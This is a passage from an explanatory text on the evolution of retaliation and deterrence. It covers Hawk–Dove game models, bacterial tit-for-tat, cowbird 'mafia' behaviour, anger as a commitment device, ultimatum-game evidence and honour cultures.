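This result depends on the payoffs. If a dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, whoever struck first would usually win, and Hawks would take over. Hawks would also do best if retreating were as bad as being injured, as it might be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life. Most animals can retreat and look for another mate, so they lose less by giving up.

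### The two conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price defined stability with two conditions. Let E(A, B) be the average payoff to strategy A when it meets strategy B. Then S is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

When T is rare, nearly everyone's opponents use S, so T does worse if the first condition holds. If T does as well as S against these opponents, it may still become more common by chance (genetic drift). Individuals using T then start meeting one another, and the second condition ensures that they do worse in those meetings than S would.

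Retaliators fail the second condition. Mice and Retaliators each get 29 whether they meet a Mouse or a Retaliator. The two behave identically until someone attacks, so nothing stops the number of Mice from drifting upwards. Maynard Smith and Price noted this tie but called Retaliator an ESS, which it isn't by their own formal definition. The geneticists J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves published corrections to the analysis in *Nature* in 1975.

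As Mice become more common among the Retaliators, aggression starts to pay. If m is the proportion of Mice, a Prober-Retaliator averages

26.9(1 − m) + 56.7m

which exceeds the Retaliators' 29 once m is above 7%. The same calculation gives 25% for Bullies and 48% for Hawks. So Prober-Retaliators can usually move in long before the population is peaceful enough for Hawks. They take advantage of the Mice, and the Mice decline. With few Mice left to exploit, Prober-Retaliators again do slightly worse than Retaliators. Mild provocation can therefore help to preserve retaliation, because it puts those who won't fight back at a disadvantage. Maynard Smith and Price add that a real population always includes some animals that are too young, old or ill to fight back, so probing may often be worthwhile.

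The table also allows a much more violent outcome. In a mixture of 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both strategies average 20.4. A Mouse would get 19.5 there, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can spread. Retaliators keep aggressors out once Retaliators are common, but a few of them can't make an already violent population peaceful.

### Hawks, Doves and Retaliators

The later *Hawk–Dove game* reduces the contest to a single choice. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight, and the loser of a fight between them loses 4, so each Hawk averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A Dove gives up the prize if its opponent fights and shares it if the opponent is peaceful. A Retaliator behaves like a Dove except against Hawks, whom it fights. The online textbook chapter *Extension to any number of strategies* gives these payoffs for the three strategies:

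| | Hawk | Dove | Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The only stable state is half Hawks and half Doves, with both averaging a payoff of 0.5. A Retaliator would average 0 in this population. It does worse than a Dove if there are any Hawks, and equally well if there are none.

A population of Retaliators gets a payoff of 1 per encounter, twice as much as the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves. But Doves can drift into it, and once they make up more than two-thirds of the population, Hawks do better than both Retaliators and Doves. Retaliators did better in the five-strategy simulation partly because it included Prober-Retaliators, which exploit Mice before the Hawks can.

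Retaliators do better if animals meet only their neighbours. In the textbook's simulations with random encounters, Retaliators tended to disappear even if every player started as one. They survived when the players stood on a grid and copied their most successful neighbour, probably because those inside a cluster of Retaliators mostly meet one another and get a payoff of 1 each time.

Ownership can make willingness to fight more stable. Berger and De Silva discuss the *bourgeois strategy*, under which an animal plays Hawk on its own territory and Dove on anyone else's. If animals are owners half the time, bourgeois players average a payoff of 1 against one another, while a Hawk or a Dove averages 0.5 against them. This meets the first ESS condition, so Doves can't spread by drift. Willingness to fight benefits the owner at every encounter, even if no intruder ever fights, because an owner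 that plays Hawk keeps the whole prize, while one that played Dove would have to share it with a peaceful intruder.

The opposite rule, under which intruders fight and owners give way, is just as stable in this game, but biologists almost never see it in nature. To explain its rarity, they have to assume some difference between the two sides, perhaps that owners value their territory more or are harder to dislodge.

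Some contests can't injure anyone, and the animal prepared to continue longer wins. Maynard Smith and Price show that no fixed limit on persistence is stable in such a contest. If every animal gave up after losing a certain amount of time and energy, one that held out slightly longer would always win. In the stable solution, animals' limits vary unpredictably. For a prize worth v, the chance that an animal is prepared to lose more than x is

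e^(−x/v)

Setting x equal to v gives about 37%. So selection can favour animals that are sometimes willing to spend more on a contest than the prize is worth.

### Bacteria that fire back

Many bacteria fight with a device called the type VI secretion system, which drives a poisoned needle into a neighbouring cell. Some species fire in random directions, whether or not an enemy is present. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* instead fires from the spot where another cell's needle has hit it. Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, asked how this behaviour could have evolved.

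The researchers simulated cells growing on a flat surface with a limited supply of food. Cells that fired at random did well against unarmed cells under a wide range of conditions. The researchers then matched these random attackers against retaliators that fired one needle for each hit. Because a retaliator has always taken a hit before it starts to fight, the attackers could always evolve a rate of fire at which they did at least as well. They did best when cells were crowded together.

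Retaliators that returned two shots for each hit beat random attackers at every rate of fire and every density the researchers tried. To see why the second shot matters, suppose two hits kill a cell and every shot lands. If the retaliator fires back once after being hit, the attacker's next shot kills the retaliator. If it fires back twice, the attacker dies before it can shoot again. But if one hit kills, the retaliator is already dying when it responds, and its second shot adds nothing to the first. In the simulations, double retaliation did no better than single retaliation when one hit killed.

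Retaliators have two other advantages. They know where the attacker is, so they can aim, and they don't waste shots when no enemy is near. Smith and colleagues removed each advantage in turn to compare them. Without the second advantage, double retaliators still won, though by less. When they couldn't aim, they lost to random attackers unless using weapons carried a very high penalty.

The retaliator benefits by killing competitors, which leaves more food for its own kind. It doesn't deter attacks, because random attackers fire at the same rate whatever happens to them. In the deterrence game, by contrast, a target that retaliates after losing the good gains nothing from the coercer's loss.

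The researchers then checked whether real *P. aeruginosa* fires more than once. They grew it beside *Vibrio cholerae*, which attacks at random, and used fluorescent labels to film each shot. In 500 cases, *P. aeruginosa* fired between one and six times from the same place within five minutes, with a median of two. *V. cholerae* never fired repeatedly from the same place in that time. When the *V. cholerae* had no working weapon, *P. aeruginosa* didn't fire at all.

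This confirms a prediction of the model, since nobody had previously measured how often the bacterium fires back. A more direct test would have the bacterium compete against a strain that fires back only once, to see whether the extra shots matter.

Even double retaliators lose to unarmed cells, which never provoke them and don't have to maintain a weapon. Under some conditions, the three types can therefore beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Random attackers beat unarmed cells, double retaliators beat random attackers, and unarmed cells beat double retaliators.

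### When other animals are watching

Animals in the models so far don't remember earlier contests. But many animals, including Siamese fighting fish and nightingales, pay attention to contests between others, according to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*. In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone added such eavesdroppers to the Hawk–Dove game. An eavesdropper fights any opponent that lost its last contest and gives way to any that won.

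*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives the formulas for Johnstone's model. With a prize of 2 and a loss of 4, the population settles at 50% Hawks, 40% eavesdroppers and 10% Doves.

| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 50% |
| Doves | 50% | 10% |
| Eavesdroppers | – | 40% |
| Contests that become fights | 25% | 44% |
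| Average payoff per contest | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Fights are more common when eavesdroppers are around, even though eavesdroppers try to avoid dangerous opponents. Their presence makes winning more valuable, because a winner can expect the next eavesdropper it meets to give way. Eavesdroppers usually leave hawks alone, since hawks have won their last contest about 69% of the time, and nearly always attack doves, which have won theirs only about 6% of the time. As with the chain store, each contest affects how later opponents behave, and some fights are worthwhile only because of that effect. But when everyone has this incentive, the fights use up most of what the animals are competing for.

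The results differ when opponents are often relatives. Baker and colleagues find that if relatedness is high enough, Doves take over and the fighting stops. Eavesdropping can be most common at intermediate relatedness, when animals benefit both from sparing relatives and from choosing which non-relatives to fight.

McElreath (2003), in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*, also extended the Hawk–Dove game to include opponents' reputations, with human societies in mind. Eavesdroppers in Johnstone's model get their information without effort, whereas people have to ask around to learn whether a stranger fights back, and they will do so only if the answer is worth the effort.

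### When knowing more makes deterrence fail

Berger and De Silva extend the deterrence game by letting a coercer check a target's reputation at a small loss. The coercer can take from everyone, respect everyone's property, or check each target and take only from those known to yield. Suppose checking lowers the coercer's payoff by 0.2, the good is worth 4 and each side loses 2 in a fight. If a proportion f of targets always fight and the rest always yield, the coercer's average payoffs are as follows.

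| Coercer's strategy | Average payoff | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Take from everyone | 4 − 6f | f is below 10% |
| Check, then take only from the weak | 4(1 − f) − 0.2 | f is between 10% and 95% |
| Respect everyone | 0 | f is above 95% |

These figures show why deterrence can't be an ESS. If every target would fight, a coercer learns nothing by checking, so those who check do worse than those who respect everyone. Once nobody checks and nobody takes, yielders can drift in, as they could when coercers had no information at all. This happens whenever checking reduces fitness, however slightly.

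Take-and-yield is still an evolutionarily stable strategy. When nearly all targets yield, checking whether a target will fight is wasted effort, so a lone fighter can't benefit from a tough reputation.

Deterrence can still last if coercers see only what a target did the last time someone took from it. A target looks tough after fighting and weak after yielding, and its reputation stays the same if nobody takes from it. Berger and De Silva show that targets then do best to fight always or never. A fighter loses 2 whenever it meets a coercer that takes from everyone, but keeps a good worth 4 whenever it meets one that checks reputations first. A yielder gets 0 from both. So fighting is better when coercers that check are more than half as common as coercers that always take.

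Suppose the population starts with a mixture of fighters and yielders. Coercers switch to checking, because it benefits them the most. Fighting then becomes the better strategy for targets, and the proportion of fighters rises. Once it passes 95%, coercers stop checking and respect everyone. If the proportion of yielders later drifts above 5%, checking becomes worthwhile again, coercers who check take from yielders, and the proportion of fighters rises again. This correction starts long before yielders reach one-third of targets, the point at which taking from everyone would benefit coercers. The proportion of fighters keeps drifting, but it stays within a range where coercers respect property.

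(Berger and De Silva assume that people who change their strategy choose whatever is best at the time. They consider this more realistic for humans than genetic inheritance.)

Deterrence collapses if coercers can see a target's whole record. A coercer that knows how often a target fights will leave it alone if it fights more than two-thirds of the time, because taking from it is then unprofitable. Targets have no reason to fight more often than that, so they all end up fighting about two-thirds of the time. Since the targets are now all alike, checking their records is no longer worth the effort, and coercers leave every target alone without checking. But a target then gains nothing by keeping up its record, so yielders return.

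This time, checking doesn't become common again and drive out the yielders. Taking from a target that fights two-thirds of the time brings the coercer 0 on average, the same as respecting the target. So coercers that take from everyone gain as much from the returning yielders as those that check first, and they avoid the 0.2 loss from checking. They spread, targets give up fighting, and the population ends up with coercers taking and targets yielding. This doesn't happen when coercers see only a target's last response, because most targets then always fight, which makes indiscriminate taking much too dangerous.

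Each coercer would prefer to know more about its target, but targets as a group are much worse off when coercers know more. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain store is either tough or weak by nature, so its past conduct reveals a lasting trait. In Berger and De Silva's model, targets can adjust how often they fight to what observers will tolerate, and they do.

The mathematical results depend on people knowing the state of the population and choosing the best response to it. Berger and De Silva also ran simulations with 10,000 players who made mistakes and copied whichever strategy had done best among 100 friends. When coercers saw only the last response, about 70% came to respect everyone, about 20% checked, and little taking or fighting remained. When coercers could see the last 35 responses, deterrence broke down. Between these extremes, targets' payoffs fell gradually as coercers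 saw more responses, and then dropped suddenly.

Deterrence also failed in the simulations if fights did too little harm. A mild fight does little harm to the target, but the coercer has little to fear from it either.

### Cowbirds that punish resistance

Retaliation can benefit exploiters as well as their victims. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Most host species accept these eggs, even when the eggs look nothing like their own. One explanation, the *mafia hypothesis*, is that cowbirds coerce hosts into accepting the eggs by returning to destroy the nests of hosts that throw them out.

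In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) tested this with 182 prothonotary warbler nests in Illinois. Warblers accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs for them. They put the nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators away, and controlled cowbirds' access by changing the size of the entrance.

| Treatment of nest | Nests | Destroyed |
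|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird egg laid, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds always shut out | 16 | 0% |

The last two rows strongly suggest that cowbirds were to blame, and that the warblers did not abandon their nests because an egg had gone missing. When cowbirds could return, nests without the cowbird's egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests that kept it, so a warbler that threw out the egg would have done worse than one that raised the cowbird chick.

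A cowbird can benefit from destroying a nest even if the warbler learns nothing from it, because warblers that lose a nest often build another, giving the cowbird a second chance to lay. Cowbirds laid eggs in 85% of the replacement nests that Hoover and Robinson followed, compared with 36% of other nests started at the same time. This may also explain why cowbirds destroyed a fifth of the nests that had never contained a cowbird egg, a habit biologists call *farming*. Unlike a kidnapper who harms a hostage, a cowbird can gain directly by carrying out its threat, which makes the threat credible.

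Evidence from elsewhere is less favourable to the mafia hypothesis. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, examined records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Young juncos were more likely to survive in the nests without a cowbird egg. The records come from projects that were not designed to test the hypothesis, but they show no sign of widespread punishment. Turner and colleagues suggest that punishment may be local or limited to a few cowbirds.

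Juncos also had little reason to comply, since only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the cowbird's egg produced any young juncos. A host has no reason to accept the egg if it would lose its own brood anyway, just as an extortioner's partner has no reason to cooperate unless the extortioner leaves it something. Warblers can raise their own young alongside a cowbird, so a threat to destroy the nest gives them a reason to accept the egg.

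*Fear of the cuckoo mafia*, the Max Planck Society's account of an evolutionary model by Maria Abou Chakra and colleagues, adds two further conditions: hosts must be able to learn, and parasites must visit the same nests more than once. A host can then throw out the first egg, lose its nest, and accept the next egg.

In the simulations in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, parasites that punish are most common when hosts behave in this way. As more hosts accept every egg from the start, punishment becomes unnecessary, and parasites that don't punish gradually replace those that do. The exploiters' threat therefore fades when it isn't used, much as a target's does. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* describes similar cycles in earlier models, in which punishment evolves again when many hosts reject eggs.

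### Punishment within animal groups

Animals that live together have many opportunities to punish one another. The biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker argued in 1995 that researchers had studied how animals repay help but largely ignored how they repay harm. According to the review *Punishment*, they define punishment as a response in which an animal harmed by another accepts a temporary loss to harm the offender, and the offender then behaves better towards it. This better behaviour makes punishment an investment like the ones in repeated games.

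Clutton-Brock and Parker thought that animals punish to establish dominance, discourage cheats and parasites, discipline their young or potential mates, and maintain cooperation. Chancellor and Isbell (2008) give several examples. Female red-backed salamanders threaten and bite partners that also court other females. High-ranking male junglefowl periodically challenge males that display signs of similar status, so a male that exaggerates its rank risks a beating.

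*Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* points out that most animal punishers are dominant members of their group. They have the most to gain from others' cooperation, because they get the best access to food and mates, and they run less risk. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* found that mothers who shared a nest did not punish partners that neglected the young. It suggests that punishment evolves more easily where the hierarchy is strong and the punisher need not fear retaliation. In a more equal group, an animal's ability to hit back may protect it from punishment as well as from theft.

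It is often hard to tell whether an attack meets the third part of the definition. Some researchers call many of these cases harassment, because the attacked animal changes its behaviour at once but there is no clear evidence that the change lasts. An animal that drives a thief away from its food benefits immediately, even if the thief comes back the next day. Such an attack is closer to resistance than to an attack that benefits the animal by changing how the thief behaves later.

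Animals also seem much readier to avenge harm to themselves than harm to others. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that captive chimpanzees punish those who steal from them. But researchers couldn't get chimpanzees to collapse a tray to keep stolen food from a thief who had robbed another chimpanzee. There are some reports, though, of chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques breaking up fights between others.

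Constant resistance is rarely the best policy for an animal that is clearly the weaker of two. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) simulated pairs that met repeatedly and differed in their chances of winning a fight. Equal sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the two were similarly strong. In most other conditions, the stable arrangement was for one animal to take the prize and the other to give way. If the animals didn't know at first which was stronger, the most successful strategies were to fight for a limited period to find out and then settle into a relationship without fights. But Chancellor and Isbell note that real subordinates test their superiors from time to time, so a dominant animal that loses its strength or its willingness to fight may soon lose its position.

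## Anger, revenge and honour as commitments

The retaliators in these biological models follow fixed rules, whereas people usually get angry before they hit back. An angry person may fight when a calm one would give in. Several economists have argued that a hot temper, though it looks like poor judgement, can protect the person who has it, much as an army can protect itself by burning the bridge behind it.

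### How anger can back an empty threat

In the deterrence game, the target loses 2 by fighting once the coercer has taken the good, so a target that considers only material results yields. Now suppose the target enjoys getting even, and the satisfaction is worth 3 to them. Fighting is then worth −2 + 3 = 1 to the target and yielding is still worth 0, so the target fights. A coercer who knows this would get −2 by taking the good and 0 by staying away, so it stays away.

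| | Calm target | Angry target |
|---|---|---|
| Material payoff from fighting | −2 | −2 |
| Satisfaction from fighting | 0 | 3 |
| Response if the coercer takes | Yields | Fights |
| Coercer's best choice | Take | Leave alone |
| Target's final material payoff | 0 | 4 |

The angry target keeps the good and never has to take revenge. Any satisfaction from revenge above 2 would have the same effect. But if each side lost 12 in a fight, the satisfaction would have to be above 12, so a temper that protects someone in small disputes may not protect them in dangerous ones.

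Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace this idea to Schelling's work on commitment. Their example is a house seller who storms out of the room over a low offer. The seller risks losing the sale, but a buyer who thinks the seller is beyond reasoning may offer more. The economist Jack Hirshleifer developed the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that natural selection shaped rage, jealousy, love and sympathy partly because they bind people to their threats and promises.

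Anger works as a commitment only if the angry person can't calm down at will. Otherwise they might calm down as soon as the coercer took the good, and a coercer who expected this would take it.

### Acting on feelings, surviving on results

The satisfaction of revenge doesn't itself help anyone raise children. To find out whether a taste for revenge could survive natural selection, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a method in 1992 now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, explain that people in such a model act rationally on their preferences, but material success determines which preferences spread. A theorist first works out how people with given feelings would treat one another, then counts only the material payoffs. Preferences that bring higher payoffs spread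 either through genes or because children imitate successful adults.

In a population of calm and angry targets, coercers who can tell the two apart take only from the calm ones. Calm targets get 0, while angry targets keep their 4. Even a single angry target does better than its neighbours, so anger spreads.

If coercers can't tell angry targets from other targets, they treat both alike. An angry target then loses 2 whenever a coercer takes from it and gains nothing extra the rest of the time, so anger dies out.

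Real coercers can probably judge tempers, but not perfectly. Suppose they misread each target with a probability of 10%.

| Proportion of targets who are angry | Coercers take from | Angry targets average | Calm targets average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18% | Everyone | −2 | 0 |
| 18% to 95% | Those who look calm | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Above 95% | Nobody | 4 | 4 |

Anger can't spread here while it is rare. If 10 targets in 100 are angry, 9 of them look angry, but so do 9 of the 90 calm ones. A coercer that takes from someone who looks angry has only an even chance of a fight, so it takes. Once more than 18% of targets are angry, an angry look predicts a fight reliably enough to deter coercers, and anger spreads. It stops spreading at about 95%, when coercers no longer risk taking even from targets who look calm. This protects the remaining calm targets, so a small minority of them survives.

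In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) find a similar pair of outcomes in a model where vengefulness can have any strength and others judge it imperfectly. In one, only unvengeful people survive, and they gain nothing from one another because they are afraid to trust each other. In the other, vengeful and unvengeful people both survive, and they cooperate.

An earlier paper, *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2003), describes a further obstacle, the *threshold problem*. In its game, one player decides whether to trust another. Without trust, both get 0. If the trusted player cooperates, both get 1, but if the trusted player cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. The victim can then give up some payoff to reduce the cheat's. Suppose the cheat loses 1 for every 0.5 the victim gives up. A mildly vengeful victim who gives up 0.2 reduces the cheat's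 payoff from 2 to 1.6, which is still more than the 1 from cooperating. A victim who gives up 0.6 reduces it to 0.8, so the cheat would have done better by cooperating.

If a temper evolved in small steps, it would at first put its owner at a disadvantage without deterring anyone. Friedman and Singh think small groups might overcome this problem, partly through shared norms about revenge.

### Faking anger

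An impostor, who looks angry but is ready to yield, does better than either type because he keeps the good when coercers stay away and avoids the fight when they don't. In the deterrence game, impostors can make up as many as a third of the targets who look angry. Above that share, coercers do better by taking from all of them, so the genuinely angry targets lose their protection too.

Maynard Smith and Price described how this problem could arise among animals. If a few animals fight recklessly against everyone, as Hawks do, others benefit from recognising and avoiding them. A more cautious animal can then gain by faking uncontrollable rage. Maynard Smith and Price thought the threat displays of some species had "an appearance of maniacal fury". But if most of the rage is fake, natural selection favours animals that partly ignore it and call the bluff.

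Friedman and Singh compare such bluffers to the viceroy butterfly. Monarch butterflies eat toxic milkweed and taste terrible, so birds learn to avoid their orange and black markings. Viceroys have evolved almost identical markings and get the same protection without eating milkweed. The mimicry works best while viceroys are scarce, because if they became common, hungry birds would find it worthwhile to try a butterfly and spit out the bad ones.

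A signal that others can't copy would solve the problem. Maynard Smith and Price suggested a possible example in musth, a state that adult male elephants enter from time to time. Glands on the side of the head produce a dark fluid that runs down the face, so other elephants can see and smell that the bull is dangerous. They keep out of his way, and after musth ends he may keep some of the rank he gained. The biologist Joyce Poole later found in Kenya that bulls in musth usually beat larger bulls that were not. Bulls in poor condition can't stay in musth for long, which may help keep the signal reliable.

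Human facial expressions are easier to fake. In the experiment in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), people decided how much of a dollar to offer a responder after reading her demand and watching a short film of her face. An actress played the responder and looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70% of the money, people offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference. Reed and DeScioli conclude that an angry face makes a doubtful threat more believable, whereas people already believe that someone might refuse less than half. But the actress was trained to look angry, so the experiment also shows that feigned anger can bring larger offers, at least from strangers watching a film.

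Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Cleverer individuals can sometimes mislead others about what they want and intend, but cleverness reduces their biological fitness. Heller and Mohlin show that, under fairly mild conditions, an outcome that gives the players the largest possible total is stable only if no player could gain more than the "effective cost of deception" by breaking it. This is roughly the fitness lost through extra cleverness divided by the probability that it fools a naive opponent. If extra cleverness reduces fitness by 0.3 and fools a naive opponent half the time, the limit is 0.6. Their result doesn't favour anger in the deterrence game, because the total there is 4 whether the target keeps the good or surrenders it.

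It is also unclear why natural selection would produce a feeling instead of a simple habit of fighting back. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* says that a fixed habit would win if people only ever played one kind of game. But people face many kinds of conflict, and one general feeling may take less mental effort than a separate rule for each.

### Revenge that nobody can see coming

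Huck and Oechssler show that vengefulness can spread even if nobody can recognise it, as long as people interact in small groups. In their game, a proposer splits 2 units either equally or very unequally, say 1.9 to 0.1. A vengeful responder refuses the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing, so the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 1.9.

Suppose that everyone in a group of 10 makes unequal offers to everyone else, and that one vengeful member refuses all nine offers received, giving up 0.9 in total. Each of the other nine loses 1.9 from having an offer refused, which never happens to the vengeful member. The vengeful member therefore ends up 1 ahead of the others, though everyone is poorer than if every offer had been accepted. In a group of 30, the vengeful member would give up 2.9 and fall behind, since the others would still lose only 1.9 each. Vengeance puts its lone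 practitioner ahead only in groups of fewer than 20.

In the deterrence game, a target that fights rather than yields loses 2 and leaves the coercer 6 worse off. The same calculation favours fighters only in groups of three or fewer. So this mechanism could explain why people refuse insulting offers, but it is a much less convincing explanation of dangerous fights.

### Refusing money to get even

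The ultimatum game gives the clearest evidence that people will pay to get even. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers much more often. In three earlier studies that Huck and Oechssler cite, 43% of proposers offered an equal split, and responders rejected more than 52% of offers below a quarter of the money. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

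With responders like these, a proposer who offers less than a quarter of the money keeps less than 48% of it on average, even if the offer is almost nothing. An equal split brings nearly 50%, because responders rarely refuse it. Even a selfish proposer could therefore make a fair offer, for fear of rejection.

Responders in ultimatum games often reject offers from strangers they will never meet again, even though refusing can't benefit them later. We would expect this if they act on a feeling without calculating its benefits each time. But it doesn't show that the feeling evolved to deter people, because responders may be following habits from daily life, where they usually do meet people again. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections when there was more money to divide, so people are less willing to get even when they have to give up more money to do it.

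### Why a threat can make its maker angrier

So far we have treated the satisfaction from fighting as a fixed amount. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) propose that it depends on what the target expected. In one version of their game, the coercer can share or grab. Sharing gives the coercer $7 and the target $13. If the coercer grabs, the target can accept $3, which leaves the coercer with $17, or punish the coercer, which leaves both with nothing.

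In the model, frustration is the difference between what the target expected and the most it can still get. A target that expected $13 and can now get only $3 has a frustration of 10. It values each dollar of harm to the coercer at 10θ, where θ (theta) measures how prone it is to anger. It can give up $3 to make the coercer lose $17, so it punishes if

10θ × 17 > 3

or if θ is above about 0.018. A target that expected a grab isn't frustrated at all, so it accepts the $3 however hot-tempered it is.

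Making a threat can therefore help to make it credible. If a target threatens to punish a grab and thinks the coercer believes the threat, the target now expects $13. A grab would then make the target angry enough to carry out the threat.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 people over 20 rounds with changing partners. They varied how much a target had to give up to punish. The table shows the results of the basic game when targets could not send messages.

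| Money target gives up by punishing | Coercers who shared | Targets who punished a grab |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 65% |
| $3 | 35% | 38% |
| $5 | 8% | 8% |

Anger protected targets well only when punishing was cheap. When punishing cost $1, a coercer could keep $9 by sharing or average about $6.60 by grabbing. When it cost $5, a coercer got $5 by sharing and averaged nearly $14 by grabbing.

When targets could send a message first, coercers shared 58% of the time across all versions, compared with 41% without messages. Targets who had made a threat punished 43% of grabs, while those who had sent some other message punished about 18% in the basic game. This fits the theory, but people who were already inclined to punish may also have been more likely to threaten. The overall rate of punishment was 30% with or without messages. With messages, targets said more often beforehand that they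 planned to punish, but many never had to because the coercer shared.

### Revenge as an evolved deterrent

The psychologists Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argued in 2013 that humans have an evolved mental system for revenge. In their view, our ancestors faced constant risks of theft, violence and betrayal. By retaliating, our ancestors taught the offender and any onlookers that exploiting them wasn't worthwhile. A second system, for forgiveness, restrains revenge when it would destroy a useful relationship.

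Billingsley and Losin (2017), in *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, explain that the forgiveness system should weigh what the victim can expect to gain from future dealings with the offender (the value of the relationship) against the risk that the offender will do further harm. A victim should be most forgiving when the value is high and the risk is low.

Several studies support this. In one, researchers asked more than 400 people to think about someone who mattered to them either a lot or a little, and drew their attention to signs that the person was or was not exploitative. People were more forgiving when the person mattered a lot and seemed unlikely to exploit them. Another study followed 337 people who had recently been hurt by someone close to them. Apologies and other peace offerings made the offenders seem more valuable and less risky, and the victims became more forgiving.

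Brain scans also suggest that people want revenge in something like the way they want other rewards. In one experiment, players could punish a partner who had betrayed their trust. While they were deciding, a brain area that responds to rewards became active, especially in those who spent more on punishment. Billingsley and Losin caution that such activity doesn't prove the players felt pleasure.

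This evidence shows that people weigh the future when they forgive, but it is weaker evidence that revenge evolved as a deterrent, because a person could learn to be lenient with valuable friends without an inherited system for it. The anthropologists Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais objected in a reply to McCullough and colleagues that revenge can be useful without being a separate adaptation, because more general emotions such as anger could produce it. *Grammar of Anger* (2017) presents one such account, in which anger evolved for bargaining and pushes others to give more weight to the angry person's interests. On this view, an angry person should calm down once the offender shows more respect, even if the offender hasn't suffered.

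Another difficulty is that people take revenge even when it can't deter anyone. Some students in Fehl and colleagues' experiment saved their fines for what they thought was the last round. Defenders of the theory can answer that our ancestors lived in small groups and usually met offenders again, so an impulse that is useless in a laboratory could once have been useful on average. This is plausible but hard to test, because it allows the theory to fit both useful and useless revenge.

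### Honour cultures

Some societies expect people to avenge insults, and despise those who don't. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that such norms develop where property is easy to steal and the law is weak. A thief can drive off a herd in one night but can't carry away a field of wheat. A herder therefore needs a reputation for violence, and has to respond even to small insults, because rivals may use them as tests. Many early settlers in the southern backcountry of the United States came from herding areas of Scotland and Ulster, and Nisbett and Cohen used their theory to explain why white men in the South killed one another more often than those in the North, especially in arguments.

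In their best-known experiments, a man working for the researchers bumped into male students in a corridor and swore at them. Observers judged that most northerners were more amused than angry, while 85% of southerners were more angry than amused. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners. In another version, a second, very large man then walked towards the student down a narrow corridor. Southerners normally stepped aside when he was about 9 feet away, but insulted southerners waited until he was about 3 feet away. The insult hardly affected when northerners stepped aside.

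These experiments show that southern students reacted more strongly to an insult, but they can't show that herding was the cause. In 2000, Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin re-examined homicides in rural southern counties and found little support for the claim that herding areas were more violent than farming ones. Pauline Grosjean found in 2014 that southern counties that had more Scottish and Irish settlers in the late 18th century still had more homicides. The connection did not hold outside the South, and Grosjean attributed the difference to the South's weaker institutions.

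Yiming Cao and colleagues tested the theory worldwide in 2021. Ethnic groups that had relied more on herding told more traditional stories about revenge, and their descendants said they were more willing to take revenge. These groups also had more armed conflicts. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to the American South, but herding may not be the cause, because herders also differ from farmers in climate, wealth and distance from governments.

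### When punishers meet cooperators

Reputations for cooperation, as well as for revenge, can keep people honest. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) compares honour cultures, where people learn who has punished cheats, with cultures where people learn who has cooperated and avoid those who haven't. In its model, strangers meet in pairs, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can then punish each other. Either kind of reputation can sustain cooperation within a group, and between two groups that use the same kind.

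Cooperation breaks down when the groups differ. Suppose a man from an honour culture can gain 1 unit by cheating someone. At home he cooperates, because the victim might do him 3 units of harm in return. A stranger from the other culture gains no reputation by punishing him and will let it go. Cheating the stranger doesn't harm his standing at home, because his own people judge him by whether he punishes. So he cheats, and members of the other group learn to avoid people like him. This can happen even if neither group is more selfish or more violent than the other.

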